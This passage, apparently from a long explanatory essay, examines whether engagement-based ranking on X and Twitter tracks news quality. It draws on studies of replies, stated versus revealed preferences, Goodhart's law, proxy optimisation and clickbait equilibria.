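In Li and Gao's data, X showed people less misinformation than reliable news, though the paper's title might suggest the opposite. Low-credibility posts received on average about a third as many impressions as high-credibility ones, and 20.6% of the total. The simulation reproduces this closely. Li and Gao claim that a weighted sum gives low-credibility posts more exposure than they would get if the formula required predicted replies and quotes. Reducing that extra exposure would increase the lead that mainstream outlets already have.

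The improvement is also modest. With thresholds between 1 and 2 on the simulation's scale, low-credibility posts lost 5% to 8% of their share of exposure. The threshold didn't change the top tenth of posts, so it mostly affected the middle of the ranking and does little for a reader who looks only at the first few items. It is attractive to a platform because the most engaging posts stay in place and the simulation predicted more engagement per exposure.

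The threshold did not pick out false claims. Li and Gao had a language model rate 400 posts, and the formula demoted the ones rated misleading slightly less than the rest. The pattern was the same for 851 posts that had attracted Community Notes, X's crowd-written fact checks. Misleading posts in this sample were not especially dependent on likes and reposts. The predictions contain little information about whether a claim is true, and combining them differently does not add any.

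Some of the limits come from the simulation. The ranking model uses 18 features, while X's used thousands, and it gives each post a single score, while X calculates one for each reader. The model does not learn from reactions to the new ranking, and the simulated users and publishers never change their habits. Li and Gao varied the model's design, its training data and other settings in 46 checks, and the threshold helped in all of them. The result is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one configuration, but every check used the same kind of simulation. They suggest a test on a real platform to measure the size of the effect.

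### What the published code leaves out

Calculating how much a weight of 5.0 on replies adds to a post's score requires the predicted chance of a reply, which comes from trained models that outsiders mostly do not have. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (2023), Solomon Messing called the released code "highly redacted" and incomplete, but saw no sign that it was fake. In May 2026, X added a miniature trained model that lets people run the whole process themselves, but it cannot reproduce the predictions behind a real reader's feed.

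Bekavac and Mayer made the most systematic list of what is missing. They audited X's older repository as updated in September 2025, not the system X released in January 2026. They traced each part of the feed back through the code and found 13 points where it depended on something X had not published, including the ranking models. All 30 ranking weights were set to zero in the published files because X supplies the real values at runtime. The August release filled that gap for the newer system.

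Other gaps are harder to close. X can experiment with different settings for different groups of users, so there may be no single set of weights in use on a given day. Mick could not confirm that X has stopped counting replies to posts labelled as reply bait, because the last switch involved is not in the public code. Published files can also contain unused code. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 code still mentions the 17 engagement weights of the 2023 system, in sections that the current feed never runs. Outsiders also cannot check that X uses the code it publishes.

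Another factor in the audit is unrelated to readers' reactions. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of authors who had bought a blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. If the newspaper had subscribed, its investigation's score would have risen from 0.18 to 0.72 for the paper's followers, ahead of a provocative post by someone who had not paid. By 2025 the multipliers no longer applied. X instead passed the author's paid status to the ranking model, which could use it to raise or lower the predictions by an amount that nobody can determine from the code.

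## What does engagement reveal about what readers value?

A feed that adds up predicted clicks, likes and replies serves readers well only if those actions show what readers value. The usual argument that they do comes from economics, where people's "revealed preferences" are what their behaviour suggests they want. If a shopper who can afford either apples or pears keeps buying apples, an economist concludes that the shopper prefers apples, whatever they say in a survey.

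The same reasoning applies to news. Readers can click on any story on the screen, and they choose the ones they want and skip the rest. A ranking that gets more clicks therefore gives them more of what they want. The argument has some force, because readers give up time when they click but nothing when they state an opinion, and because ranking by clicks leaves the choice to readers instead of an editor or an engineer.

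Using engagement to measure news quality depends on several assumptions. Clicking a story has to show interest in it, and skipping it has to show a lack of interest. Readers have to be responding to the story itself rather than its place on the screen. Their choices in the moment have to match what they want on reflection, and what they want has to be good journalism.

### Why people click or skip

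In *What clicks actually mean*, Groot Kormelink and Costera Meijer (2018) studied how clicks relate to interest by asking 56 people in the Netherlands to browse the news and say whatever went through their minds. They identified 30 considerations for clicking or not clicking.

Some reasons people click on or skip a story have little to do with how much they value it. In the interviews described in American Press Institute's *Why we click on news stories*, people clicked because they couldn't place a familiar name, or because the news irritated them, as an article about an anti-gay law in Uganda did. They skipped stories that were too long for their commute or that seemed to start in the middle. They also skipped stories on topics they cared about when the headline already gave most of the information.

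Ranking by clicks puts a news investigation into a council at a disadvantage, because hurried readers can get the main point from a headline such as "Councillor steered road contracts to brother's firm", whereas they have to click on "What the driver did next" to learn anything. If a thousand people see the first headline and eight click, many of the other 992 may have learned something they wanted to know, but a model trained only on clicks treats all of them as uninterested. Feeds that also measure how long people linger on a post may detect some of that interest.

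Interviews with 56 people can show that these reasons exist, but not how many of a platform's clicks each one explains.

### Position and like counts

Readers also choose from a list that somebody else has arranged and labelled. In *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They asked 370 people in the United States to pick one article from each of four lists, on climate change, immigration, gender policies and vaccination, for a total of 1,480 choices. Each list had ten articles about the same event, in random order. Participants saw each article's headline and whether it leaned left, centre or right, but not its outlet.

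For 204 of the participants, the articles also displayed like and share counts, which the researchers assigned at random. The top article got 17.8% of the clicks and the bottom one got 7.8%. The article with the most likes got 21%, and the one with the fewest got 7.2%. If position and counts made no difference, each of these articles would have got about 10%.

Because chance decided which articles had the most likes, those articles were on average no more important or better reported than the others. They still got almost three times as many clicks as the articles with the fewest likes. Like counts also predicted people's choices better than an article's position or how well its politics matched the reader's.

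The effect may be smaller on a real platform. The researchers exaggerated the differences between the counts to make them noticeable, hid the outlets' names, and required a choice from every list. A reader who could see that one article came from a trusted newspaper would have had another basis for choosing.

Correcting for visible like counts is harder than correcting for position. Outside an experiment, popular posts usually differ from unpopular ones in content, so it is difficult to tell how many people clicked because of the content and how many because of the like count.

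### The impulsive self and the reflective self

Readers who ignore positions and like counts may still choose things they would rather not have chosen. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to eating potato chips at a party. The host cannot tell from an empty bowl whether the guest who emptied it wants it refilled or hopes the host will put it somewhere else.

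Their mathematical model divides each user into an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever post is on the screen, and a reflective self, which considers the whole session. A session has two stages. In the first, the reflective self still gets value from the posts. After each post, it wants to continue with probability q, so this stage lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average. Each post gives the reflective self an average value of v, but takes time the person could have spent on something else worth W.

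In the second stage the reflective self has had enough, but the person leaves only when a post fails to hook the impulsive self. Each post hooks it with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. This stage adds p/(1 − p) posts on average, and they cost time without giving the reflective self anything. Adding the stages together gives:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

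benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

A higher p makes the session longer and the benefit smaller. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and stays away if it expects a negative benefit. The table shows the results for made-up values of v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.9.

| Moreishness (p) | Posts per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 16 |
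| 0.9 | 19 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.96 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length would see steady improvement as sessions grew from 10 posts to 29, even though the user had lost almost all the benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, sessions are longest at the value where the user's benefit is exactly zero. While the benefit is still positive, raising p slightly always lengthens the session, but once the benefit reaches zero, any further increase makes the user suddenly quit.

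Longer sessions can also be good for people. A higher q lengthens sessions because the reflective self wants to read more, and moreish posts may also be more valuable. If v in the example rose steadily from 3 to 4 as p went from 0 to 1, the benefit would grow until p reached about 0.68 and then shrink, while sessions would keep getting longer. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the good case to salad and the bad one to chips. A platform cannot tell from session length alone which case applies.

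Return visits may not reveal what readers value either. At p = 0.95, the user in the table still returns, even though the benefit is only 1 out of a possible 20. This result assumes that people visit whenever they expect any benefit, but real users might visit less often as the benefit falls. The model shows what can happen and does not estimate p for any actual feed. It also treats the reflective self's wishes as the person's true preferences, and someone who enjoys spending an evening on umbrella stories might disagree with that.

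### Which posts users say they want

Researchers can look for such a conflict by asking people about the posts in their own feeds. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). They collected the first ten posts from each person's engagement-ranked feed and the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed, then mixed the two sets and asked, for each post, whether the person wanted to see posts like it.

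Users rated the engagement-ranked posts slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. Among political posts, however, they rated the engagement-ranked ones 0.18 standard deviations lower, and judged the people who wrote those political posts to be much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-ranked feed. People's behavior therefore conflicted with their ratings on politics, which makes up much of the news.

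Milli and colleagues then simulated feeds based on stated preferences, meaning what users say they want when asked. From the roughly 20 posts each person had rated, they kept the ten the person most wanted to see. The new feeds contained less anger and less hostility between political camps, but almost entirely because they had fewer posts from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. A reader who supports the corrupt councillor's party might well ask for fewer stories like the investigation.

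The side effect may be avoidable. Milli and colleagues tried breaking ties between equally rated posts by choosing the ones without partisan hostility, instead of choosing at random. That greatly reduced hostile posts without giving people more from their own side. A real platform would also have far more than 20 posts to choose from, and could perhaps find polite ones from political opponents.

### Personal values and X's feed

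A later study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared X's ranking with people's general values instead of their opinions of individual posts. The researchers collected the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024. Participants reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, including tradition, caring and the protection of nature. A language model trained on human judgments labelled the values that posts expressed.

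The researchers ranked values by how much they raised the chance that a post from a followed account would appear in X's main feed, then compared that ranking with each person's own ranking of the values. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly, −1 that one was the reverse of the other, and 0 that they were unrelated.

Posts from accounts that users followed matched the users' values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.302. The values that X amplified correlated weakly and negatively with Democrats' values in both studies (−0.229 and −0.199). For Republicans, the correlation was close to zero in both (−0.041 and 0.037).

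People's values don't directly determine which stories they want to read. Someone who cares most about honesty may be especially keen to read about a dishonest councillor. A negative correlation is therefore weaker evidence that readers don't want a feed than the direct answers Milli and colleagues collected.

Epstein and colleagues also checked which posts people reacted to, and found a difference between kinds of engagement.

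| Action | Correlation with Democrats' values | Correlation with Republicans' values |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Like | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Reply | −0.070 | 0.056 |

They suggest that Democrats often reply to posts that conflict with their values, and that X, which weighted predicted replies heavily, therefore showed them more such posts. They did not test this explanation causally, and the data include few replies. The analysis used 961 actions by 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies.

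Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a summary from the university institute that partly funded the work, claims more than these figures show. It reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. But likes and reposts, which were far more common than replies, mostly went to posts that fitted people's values.

404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that X did not answer a request for comment, and Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* notes that the company had not formally responded. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, did reply in a post on 18 August. He confirmed that X had once favoured replies, but wrote that this was "no longer true". He said X had known that angry replies led people to see more infuriating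 posts, and in July it gave predicted replies a "15x boost" on friends' posts. According to Bier, this had reduced ragebait, meaning posts that provoke anger to get a reaction, by an order of magnitude.

Bier gave no measurements to support the claimed reduction. In the code that X released five days earlier, the bonus for people who follow each other adds 15 points to the reply weight, which only quadruples it. Still, Bier did not dispute that angry replies had shaped people's feeds. He supported the explanation that Epstein and colleagues could only propose, and said that X had since fixed the problem.

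### Are replies a sign of thought or anger?

Li and Gao treat replies as a sign of thought, and found relatively more of them on posts linking to mainstream news than on posts linking to low-credibility sites. Epstein and colleagues found that replies matched people's values less well than likes or reposts did. They also cite earlier research on a "confrontation effect", in which people engage more with content that clashes with their politics.

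Both findings can be true because Li and Gao sorted posts by the credibility of the linked site, while Epstein and colleagues sorted them by the values the posts expressed. A Democrat who writes a furious reply to an accurate report about a Republican tax bill adds to the evidence for both findings. The reader cared enough to write a reply, but may have hated the post or barely read it.

This makes it hard to choose a weight for replies. A lower weight could reduce the number of infuriating posts, but also demote accurate reports that people argue about. A higher weight could promote the council investigation if it starts a debate, but would do even more to promote the post by the man who called everyone on the council a thief. A platform could try to tell these cases apart by analysing the text of the replies. Epstein and colleagues labelled the posts rather than the replies, so their data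 do not show how many replies were angry.

### Experiments with news articles

The Twitter and X studies covered posts of every kind. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) focused on news, with 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. Half the posts came from unreliable, conspiratorial or highly partisan sources. Participants then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much they wanted similar content in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from the high-quality sources, but they showed no such preference in their reactions.

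The study cannot show how common this gap is, because Kim and colleagues deliberately excluded the four people who did not have one. Judging by their recruitment figures, 34 of 38 otherwise eligible people had a gap, but the test made one easy to find. People met the criterion if they reacted to low-quality news after giving that kind of content no more than one coin. They had only ten coins but could react to as many posts as they liked. Someone who wanted nine serious stories for every silly one could give the silly category one coin, react to one silly post, and be counted as having a gap.

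*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) gives stronger evidence from a much larger experiment. The researchers first asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read various news articles. They trained models to predict both answers, then recommended one article to each of 6,488 new participants. Each participant got the article they were predicted to "actually" want most, the one they were predicted to "ideally" want most, or a random one.

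For 2,504 people, the models based on "actual" and "ideal" preferences would have recommended different articles. The "actual" model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal, and the "ideal" model an article of personal finance tips. When the recommendation matched actual preferences, 52% chose to read it, compared with 40% for ideal preferences. All participants then read their recommended article, whatever they had chosen. Those given the "actual" recommendation enjoyed it more (4.02 out of 7, compared with 3.52). Those given the "ideal" recommendation felt more strongly that reading it had made them better off (3.91, compared with 3.20) and were willing to pay about a fifth more for the service.

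People's choices of what to read revealed something they valued, because the more popular recommendations were also more enjoyable. Both kinds of personalised recommendation did better than random articles on every measure. But a system that maximised clicks would have picked the articles people considered less worthwhile.

### Problems with stated preferences

A defender of revealed preference can reply that people's answers are no more reliable than their clicks. People may give the answer that makes them look good, which researchers call social desirability bias, or describe the person they would like to be. Khambatta and colleagues encouraged the second kind of answer by asking what people would "ideally" read. Someone who feels virtuous after reading about pensions may also report being better off without having learned anything useful.

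When what readers do conflicts with what they say they prefer, the conflict can be interpreted in two ways. *News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 48 markets in which 77% of people had watched online news videos in the past week, although most said they would rather read. Capozza and colleagues take this as a sign that publishers and platforms are pushing video. Someone who trusts behaviour more than surveys could conclude that people like video more than they admit.

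The wording of a question also matters. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce social desirability bias by asking participants to build a feed for a fictional person, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist. Participants said they valued political diversity, and their feeds mixed the two sides about as much as a ranking by engagement did. The Twitter users studied by Milli and colleagues rated posts for themselves and tended to reject posts from their opponents. People may want other citizens to see a wider range of views than they want to see themselves.

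Stated preferences are still somewhat useful despite these problems. If people had only been trying to look good, they would probably have welcomed more of their opponents' posts, so the Twitter ratings seem to include some honest dislike. But surveys, like engagement, are only a proxy for what readers value, and they have their own errors.

### Do readers want good journalism?

Even a perfect measure of what readers want would not measure news quality. Capozza and colleagues describe an experiment by Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024) that changed people's beliefs about whether a news outlet was biased. Demand fell when people thought the outlet was biased against their side, but not when they thought it was biased in their favour. The economists estimated that readers put about equal weight on accuracy and on having their beliefs confirmed. A feed that fully satisfied them would therefore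 sometimes rank a story that confirms their beliefs above a more accurate one.

Readers may also want good journalism more than their clicks suggest. Capozza and colleagues report on a 2026 study by Martin, Vasserman and Pfiffer, who used chance differences in when readers reached a paywall to find out which stories persuaded them to subscribe. Readers were willing to pay for coverage of subjects such as local politics and public health, and engagement data severely underestimated demand for investigative journalism.

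Paying for a subscription is also behaviour, so this conflict is between two kinds of revealed preference. A reader may click on the umbrella story but pay monthly for the newspaper that investigated the council. Only about one in five Americans pays for online news, though, so for most people a platform has no such payments to learn from.

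## Why does a signal stop tracking quality once it decides the ranking?

A signal can track quality fairly well across all the stories on a platform but poorly among the few at the top. Suppose researchers rated a random sample of stories and found that the better ones tended to get more clicks. Ranking by clicks would put some good journalism at the top, but less than a designer would expect from the sample, even if no publisher changed anything. This shortfall can grow once the ranking starts to influence what people click, and again once publishers learn what ranks well.

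### Picking the winner

Let a story's engagement be the sum of its quality, Q, and its appeal for reasons that have nothing to do with quality, G:

engagement = Q + G

Suppose Q and G are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with the same spread. Quality is measured in standard deviations above the average, so a story with a quality of 1 is better than about 84% of the others. Engagement and quality then have a correlation of 0.71 across all stories, which makes engagement look like a good proxy for quality.

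An editor who could see Q and chose the best of 1,000 stories would get one with an expected quality of 3.24. Choosing the story with the most engagement gives 2.29. The winner's engagement averages 4.58, and because Q and G vary equally, each accounts for half of it. If G has s times the spread of Q, the result is:

expected quality of the winner = 3.24 / √(1 + s²)

With s = 2, the expected quality falls to 1.45, while the winner's engagement rises to 7.25. People at a platform that measured only engagement would think its top story had improved.

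A larger pool still helps in this example. With equal spreads, the most engaging of a million stories has an expected quality of about 3.44. But this depends on G following a bell curve, which makes extreme values very rare. An engagement of 6 is about 8,000 times more likely to come from a story with a quality of 3 and a G of 3 than from a story of average quality with a G of 6.

The odds reverse if G is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the chance that G exceeds x is 1/x² for any x above 1. An engagement of 20 is then about 55 times more likely to come from an average story with a G of 20 than from an excellent one with a Q of 3 and a G of 17, because a G of 20 is only slightly rarer than a G of 17, while a Q of 3 is far rarer than an average Q. The most engaging story out of 1,000 has an expected quality of about 0.08, and the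 most engaging out of a million about 0.003. Choosing between two stories by engagement still helps a little, but as the pool grows, the winner is increasingly just the story with the highest G.

This result applies best to lists ranked by raw counts of views or shares, where a few items get thousands of times as many as the rest. A score built from predicted probabilities, like X's, can still favour G heavily, but only up to a limit, because no probability can exceed 1.

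### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

The shortfall from 3.24 to 2.29 is an example of regressional Goodhart, a term David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant use in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). Selecting for a proxy also selects for whatever separates it from the target. The umbrella headline outranks the council investigation because people's curiosity about the driver gives it a large G.

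Extremal Goodhart happens when a relationship that holds for ordinary values breaks down at extreme ones. Someone who spends four minutes on an article instead of one has probably found it more worthwhile. But the pages with the longest reading times may be fifty-part slideshows, or articles that people left open while they did something else. A model fitted to ordinary articles would not predict this.

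In causal Goodhart, someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the target. A newspaper might notice that its best local reporting gets the most comments, then put "Do you trust your councillor? Tell us below" under every story. Comments increase but the reporting stays the same, because good reporting caused comments, not the other way round.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own. If the owner of the umbrella website learns that replies count heavily, they can end the next story by asking whether the driver should have kept the umbrella. Spam sites that imitate newspapers to rank in search are another example. Manheim and Garrabrant's categories can overlap, but they call for different responses. Better measurement reduces regressional error, for example, but an adversary may adapt to the better measure too.

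### What the objective leaves out

A ranking objective usually leaves out some things that people value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell model a person who values several attributes and always prefers more of each, but the attributes compete for limited resources. An optimiser receives an objective that includes only some of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimiser keeps improving its objective and eventually settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were above that level, the optimiser could reduce it and use the freed resources to increase one that the objective includes.

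In a feed, the limited resource could be space. Suppose its slots can hold any combination of appeal, a, and important news, i, where a² + i² is at most 100. Readers value the total, a + i, but the system maximises only a.

| Stage | Appeal (a) | Important news (i) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| After removing items with neither | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| After full optimisation | 10 | 0 | 10 |

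Ranking by engagement improves the feed at first, because the system begins by replacing items that are both dull and unimportant. A designer who tested the feed at that stage would find readers better off. Once those items are gone, the system can add appeal only by removing important news. The final loss depends on how low the omitted attribute can go. The loss is limited if trivia is the worst that can replace important news, but greater if damaging falsehoods can. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which total value falls without limit.

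The theorem assumes that the optimiser never stops and the objective never changes. Real ranking systems make imperfect predictions, and their owners revise the systems. The theorem also assumes that the omitted attribute contributes nothing to the objective. If important news brought enough readers back, a system that maximised return visits would keep some of it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can avoid the worst outcome by keeping the omitted attributes from changing, or by updating the objective as the optimiser works. X's repeated changes to its weights resemble updating the objective, which works only if somebody notices what is getting worse.

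An objective can also count the right event without measuring how much it was worth. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that shows a reader two items on each visit. The reader picks whichever is worth more at that moment, or neither. Popular items are worth about 1 to everyone. Niche items are worth −1 to most people but a great deal to a small fraction, which brings their average value to zero. A story about road contracts might be a niche item that matters a lot to the few people who live on the unrepaired road.

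Besbes and colleagues prove that if the fraction of readers who love niche items is small enough, always showing two popular items maximises engagement. About 84% of visits then lead to a choice. Replacing one popular item with a niche one can raise that rate to at most 100% for readers who love niche items, because a click counts once however much the story is worth to them. The same change lowers the rate to about 76% for everyone else.

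Their alternative first shows one popular item and one niche item, then switches to two popular items if the reader's choices suggest no special interest in the niche. If the platform gives each visit 90% of the weight of the previous one, this policy produces 1.2% less engagement than the engagement-maximising policy but 51.1% more value for readers. If the platform counts only the current visit, it loses 10.6% of its engagement for a 29.3% gain in value, because it gives up engagement to test the reader's interests and never benefits from what it learns.

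These percentages come from the model's assumptions, not from data on a real platform. The gain is also very uneven. If one reader in a hundred loves the niche, that reader values it at 99, while the other ninety-nine are slightly worse off during the experiment. Still, readers in this model always choose what they value most, so engagement can miss most of a story's worth even without the impulsive clicking that Kleinberg and colleagues describe.

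### How popularity can crowd out accuracy

So far, we have assumed that a story's engagement doesn't depend on its rank. In practice, people click more on whatever is at the top, and those clicks help keep it there. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) uses a model to show how this loop can push out accurate stories even when the supply of stories stays the same.

In a hypothetical town, people disagree about how corrupt the council is. In fact, one councillor is corrupt. Each person starts with an impression that may be too harsh or too generous, and each news story also errs in one direction or the other. The impressions and the stories each follow a bell curve centred on the truth, so most of both are roughly right.

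Readers arrive one at a time. Before clicking, they can see only which side a story is on, and most prefer their own side. They are also more likely to click on stories near the top. After reading a story, someone may like or share it, but only if it is close to that person's own view and the person is the type who likes and shares at all. The chance of being that type rises with distance from the middle. In the simplest version it is:

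P(active) = 1 − e^(−d²/2)

Here d is the person's distance from the middle in standard deviations. The chance is zero for someone exactly in the middle, 39% at a distance of 1, and 86% at a distance of 2.

A click adds 1 to a story's popularity, and a like or share adds a further η. The next reader sees the stories in order of popularity. After many readers, the clicks on stories at position y are approximately:

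clicks(y) ∝ (1 + η × μ(y)) × f(y)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", f(y) is the supply of stories at that position, and μ(y) is how often people who click on such a story like or share it. When η is zero, clicks follow the supply and cluster around the truth. When η is large, clicks follow the likes and shares, which come mostly from people far from the middle, so the distribution of clicks develops two humps, one on each side of the truth. Stories saying that one councillor is corrupt still exist, but they fall in the ranking because the people who agree with them rarely like or share them.

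In simulations by Germano and colleagues, raising the weight η from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between the truth and the stories people clicked on from 2.4 to 3.6. Total engagement also rose, so a platform that wanted engagement would choose the high weight. Germano and colleagues prove that both effects hold generally in the model, using an approximation for the relationship between popularity and rank that their simulations support.

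The result depends on the assumption that the truth sits in the middle of public opinion, which makes a story far from the middle inaccurate by definition. That assumption fits the example of the man who calls everyone on the council a thief, but not a town where nearly everyone wrongly believes that the council is honest. In that town, the investigation would be accurate but far from the middle. Germano and colleagues acknowledge that the results may change when the truth is far from the point that divides the two sides.

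### Testing the loop with people

Two of the model's three creators helped to test a version of it in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first showed 432 Americans lists of ten articles in random order. Moving an article up one place made a click about 9% more likely. About half of the people at either political extreme liked or shared what they had clicked on, compared with 30% to 40% of those nearer the centre. The model's assumption that people at the extremes are more active therefore holds, but the difference is much smaller than in its formula, where people in the middle never like or share anything.

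Then 1,534 people used lists that changed in response to earlier participants. Half of the lists counted only clicks and were the same for everyone. In the other half, a click followed by a like or share counted 101 times as much as a click alone, and left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning readers had separate rankings. These lists led both left- and right-leaning readers to click about 20% more on the most partisan articles from their own side. Centrist articles fell from an average position of 2.4 in the shared lists to 3.9 for left-leaning readers and 5.5 for right-leaning ones.

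The experiment confirms that such a loop can work on real people within about 250 clicks, but it doesn't show that accurate stories lose out. D'Ignazi and colleagues classified articles by their outlet's political leaning, not by whether they were true. Their "extreme" category included outlets that the aggregator Ground News labels "Left" or "Right", as well as those it labels "Far Left" or "Far Right".

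The experiment changed personalisation and the reward for likes and shares at the same time, so it cannot separate their effects. In the accompanying simulations, personalisation had the stronger effect on polarisation, but Germano and colleagues found that it has almost no effect on misinformation in their model. The experiment therefore does not test the part of the theory that matters most for news quality, that rewarding likes and shares crowds out accurate stories. The Facebook evidence that Germano and colleagues present does not test it either. In Italian and American surveys, people who got political information online became more likely to report extreme views after the site's 2018 ranking change, but the surveys did not measure the accuracy of what people read.

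### What headline tests reveal

Publishers can also change what they offer, and headlines are the easiest thing to change. Claire Robertson and colleagues analysed 22,743 Upworthy experiments on randomly chosen visitors, which show how much difference a headline can make. The experiments included about 105,000 headline variations, with 370 million views and 5.7 million clicks.

The tests held Q fixed and changed only G. Each extra negative word increased clicks by a small amount, 2.3%, which at Upworthy's average rate takes a headline from about 15.4 clicks per 1,000 views to 15.8. But adding a word takes almost no effort, while examining procurement records takes four months. A publisher that tests four or five headlines per story and keeps the winner will also accumulate many such small advantages.

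Among negative emotions, sad words increased clicks, fearful words reduced them, and angry words made no clear difference. Positive words were slightly more common than negative ones in Upworthy's headlines, even though they lowered the click rate. Upworthy built its site around testing headlines, yet it evidently could have gained more clicks by making them more negative.

*Reading Dies in Complexity* (Hillary Shulman, David Markowitz and Todd Rogers, 2024), a later analysis of more than 30,000 headline experiments from The Washington Post and Upworthy, found that simpler headlines also got more clicks. A clear headline may help readers without making the reporting any better. G can therefore include useful presentation as well as tricks, and a click count does not distinguish between them.

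The experiments do not show how publishers respond over time. A newspaper might write better headlines and keep its reporters, or it might pay for the headline tests by cutting the investigations team. Working out which is more likely requires a model of how publishers divide their effort.

### Quality and tricks at the same time

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, provide such a model. Quality in their game is effort that raises engagement and benefits the reader. Tricks also raise engagement, but they annoy the reader and give the publisher more engagement for the money. The game has four steps:

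1. Every publisher decides how much quality, q, and how many tricks, k, to put into one story, without knowing what the others will do.
2. A reader arrives with a certain tolerance for tricks, t.
3. The platform ignores stories that would leave this reader worse off than reading nothing, and recommends the most engaging of the rest.
4. The reader reads it, and its publisher earns 1. All publishers pay their costs, including the ones nobody read.

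In the simplest version, the formulas are:

engagement = q + k

reader's benefit = b + q − k/t

publisher's cost = q + γk

Here b is the benefit of a story that took no effort, such as a copied press release, and γ is the cost of a unit of tricks relative to a unit of quality. Immorlica and colleagues look for an equilibrium, in which no publisher can expect to gain by changing strategy. In equilibrium, publishers choose at random from a range of options, because a rival could narrowly outdo any predictable choice.

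Suppose there are two publishers, tricks are free, and both b and t equal 1. Each publisher adds tricks until the reader is barely willing to read, which happens when k = 1 + q. A publisher that wants more engagement then has to add quality to offset the extra tricks. Quality and tricks therefore rise together, and the best-reported story also has the most manipulative headline. The table uses the paper's equilibrium formulas to compare three ways of choosing the story.

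| Platform recommends | Average quality of story read | Average tricks | Reader's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most engaging story | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| A random story | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The highest-quality story | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |

Random recommendation gives publishers no reason to make any effort, so the reader gets a copied press release with an honest headline. Engagement ranking produces better reporting, but the tricks cancel out the whole benefit to the reader. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when all readers have the same tolerance and b is positive, engagement ranking always leaves them worse off than random recommendation. The theorem is about how much readers benefit, and in this example engagement ranking still does better than random for a platform that targets only the quality of the journalism.

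When the cost of tricks, γ, rises from 0 to 0.5, the average quality of the story read drops from 0.67 to about 0.14. Publishers still need tricks to compete, so they spend money on them that would otherwise have gone into reporting. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could therefore improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, because publishers would waste less effort working out how to exploit them. X's code releases would be an example.

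### Which assumptions matter

That advice, like the link between quality and tricks, depends on readers knowing how much they will value a story before they read it. Publishers add quality only because readers would otherwise refuse the story. Real clickbait works because people are disappointed only after they click, and those who believe a false claim about a councillor may never be disappointed. If readers cannot tell what a story is worth, publishers can add tricks without adding quality, and making tricks easier to produce might only lead publishers to use more of them.

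The comparison with random recommendation also depends on b, the value to readers of a no-effort story. If b is zero or negative, readers get no benefit under either system. When readers differ in their tolerance for tricks, Immorlica and colleagues show that engagement ranking beats random recommendation in some cases and loses in others. They also show that with enough variety among readers, ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement. Publishers who aim for one narrow group have less to gain, so they invest less, and the platform has worse stories to choose from.

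Immorlica and colleagues looked for the link between quality and tricks in the Twitter survey data that Milli and colleagues collected. They used readers' ratings of how angry an author seemed as a proxy for tricks, and the number of likes as a proxy for quality. In the engagement-ranked feeds the correlation was weak, at 0.13 overall and 0.09 for political tweets. Likes are also a poor proxy for quality in this test because they are an engagement signal. If anger attracts likes, the correlation would be positive even if nobody had put any effort into quality.

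### When a proxy is harmless

A proxy does no harm to a ranking if a higher score always means a better story. Even when it doesn't, the damage is small if appeal unrelated to quality (G) varies little. If G has half the spread of Q, the most engaging of 1,000 stories has an expected quality of 2.90, compared with 3.24 for the best story. G may vary this little among stories on the same event with similar headlines, but this is much less likely in a feed that ranks an investigation against an item about an umbrella.

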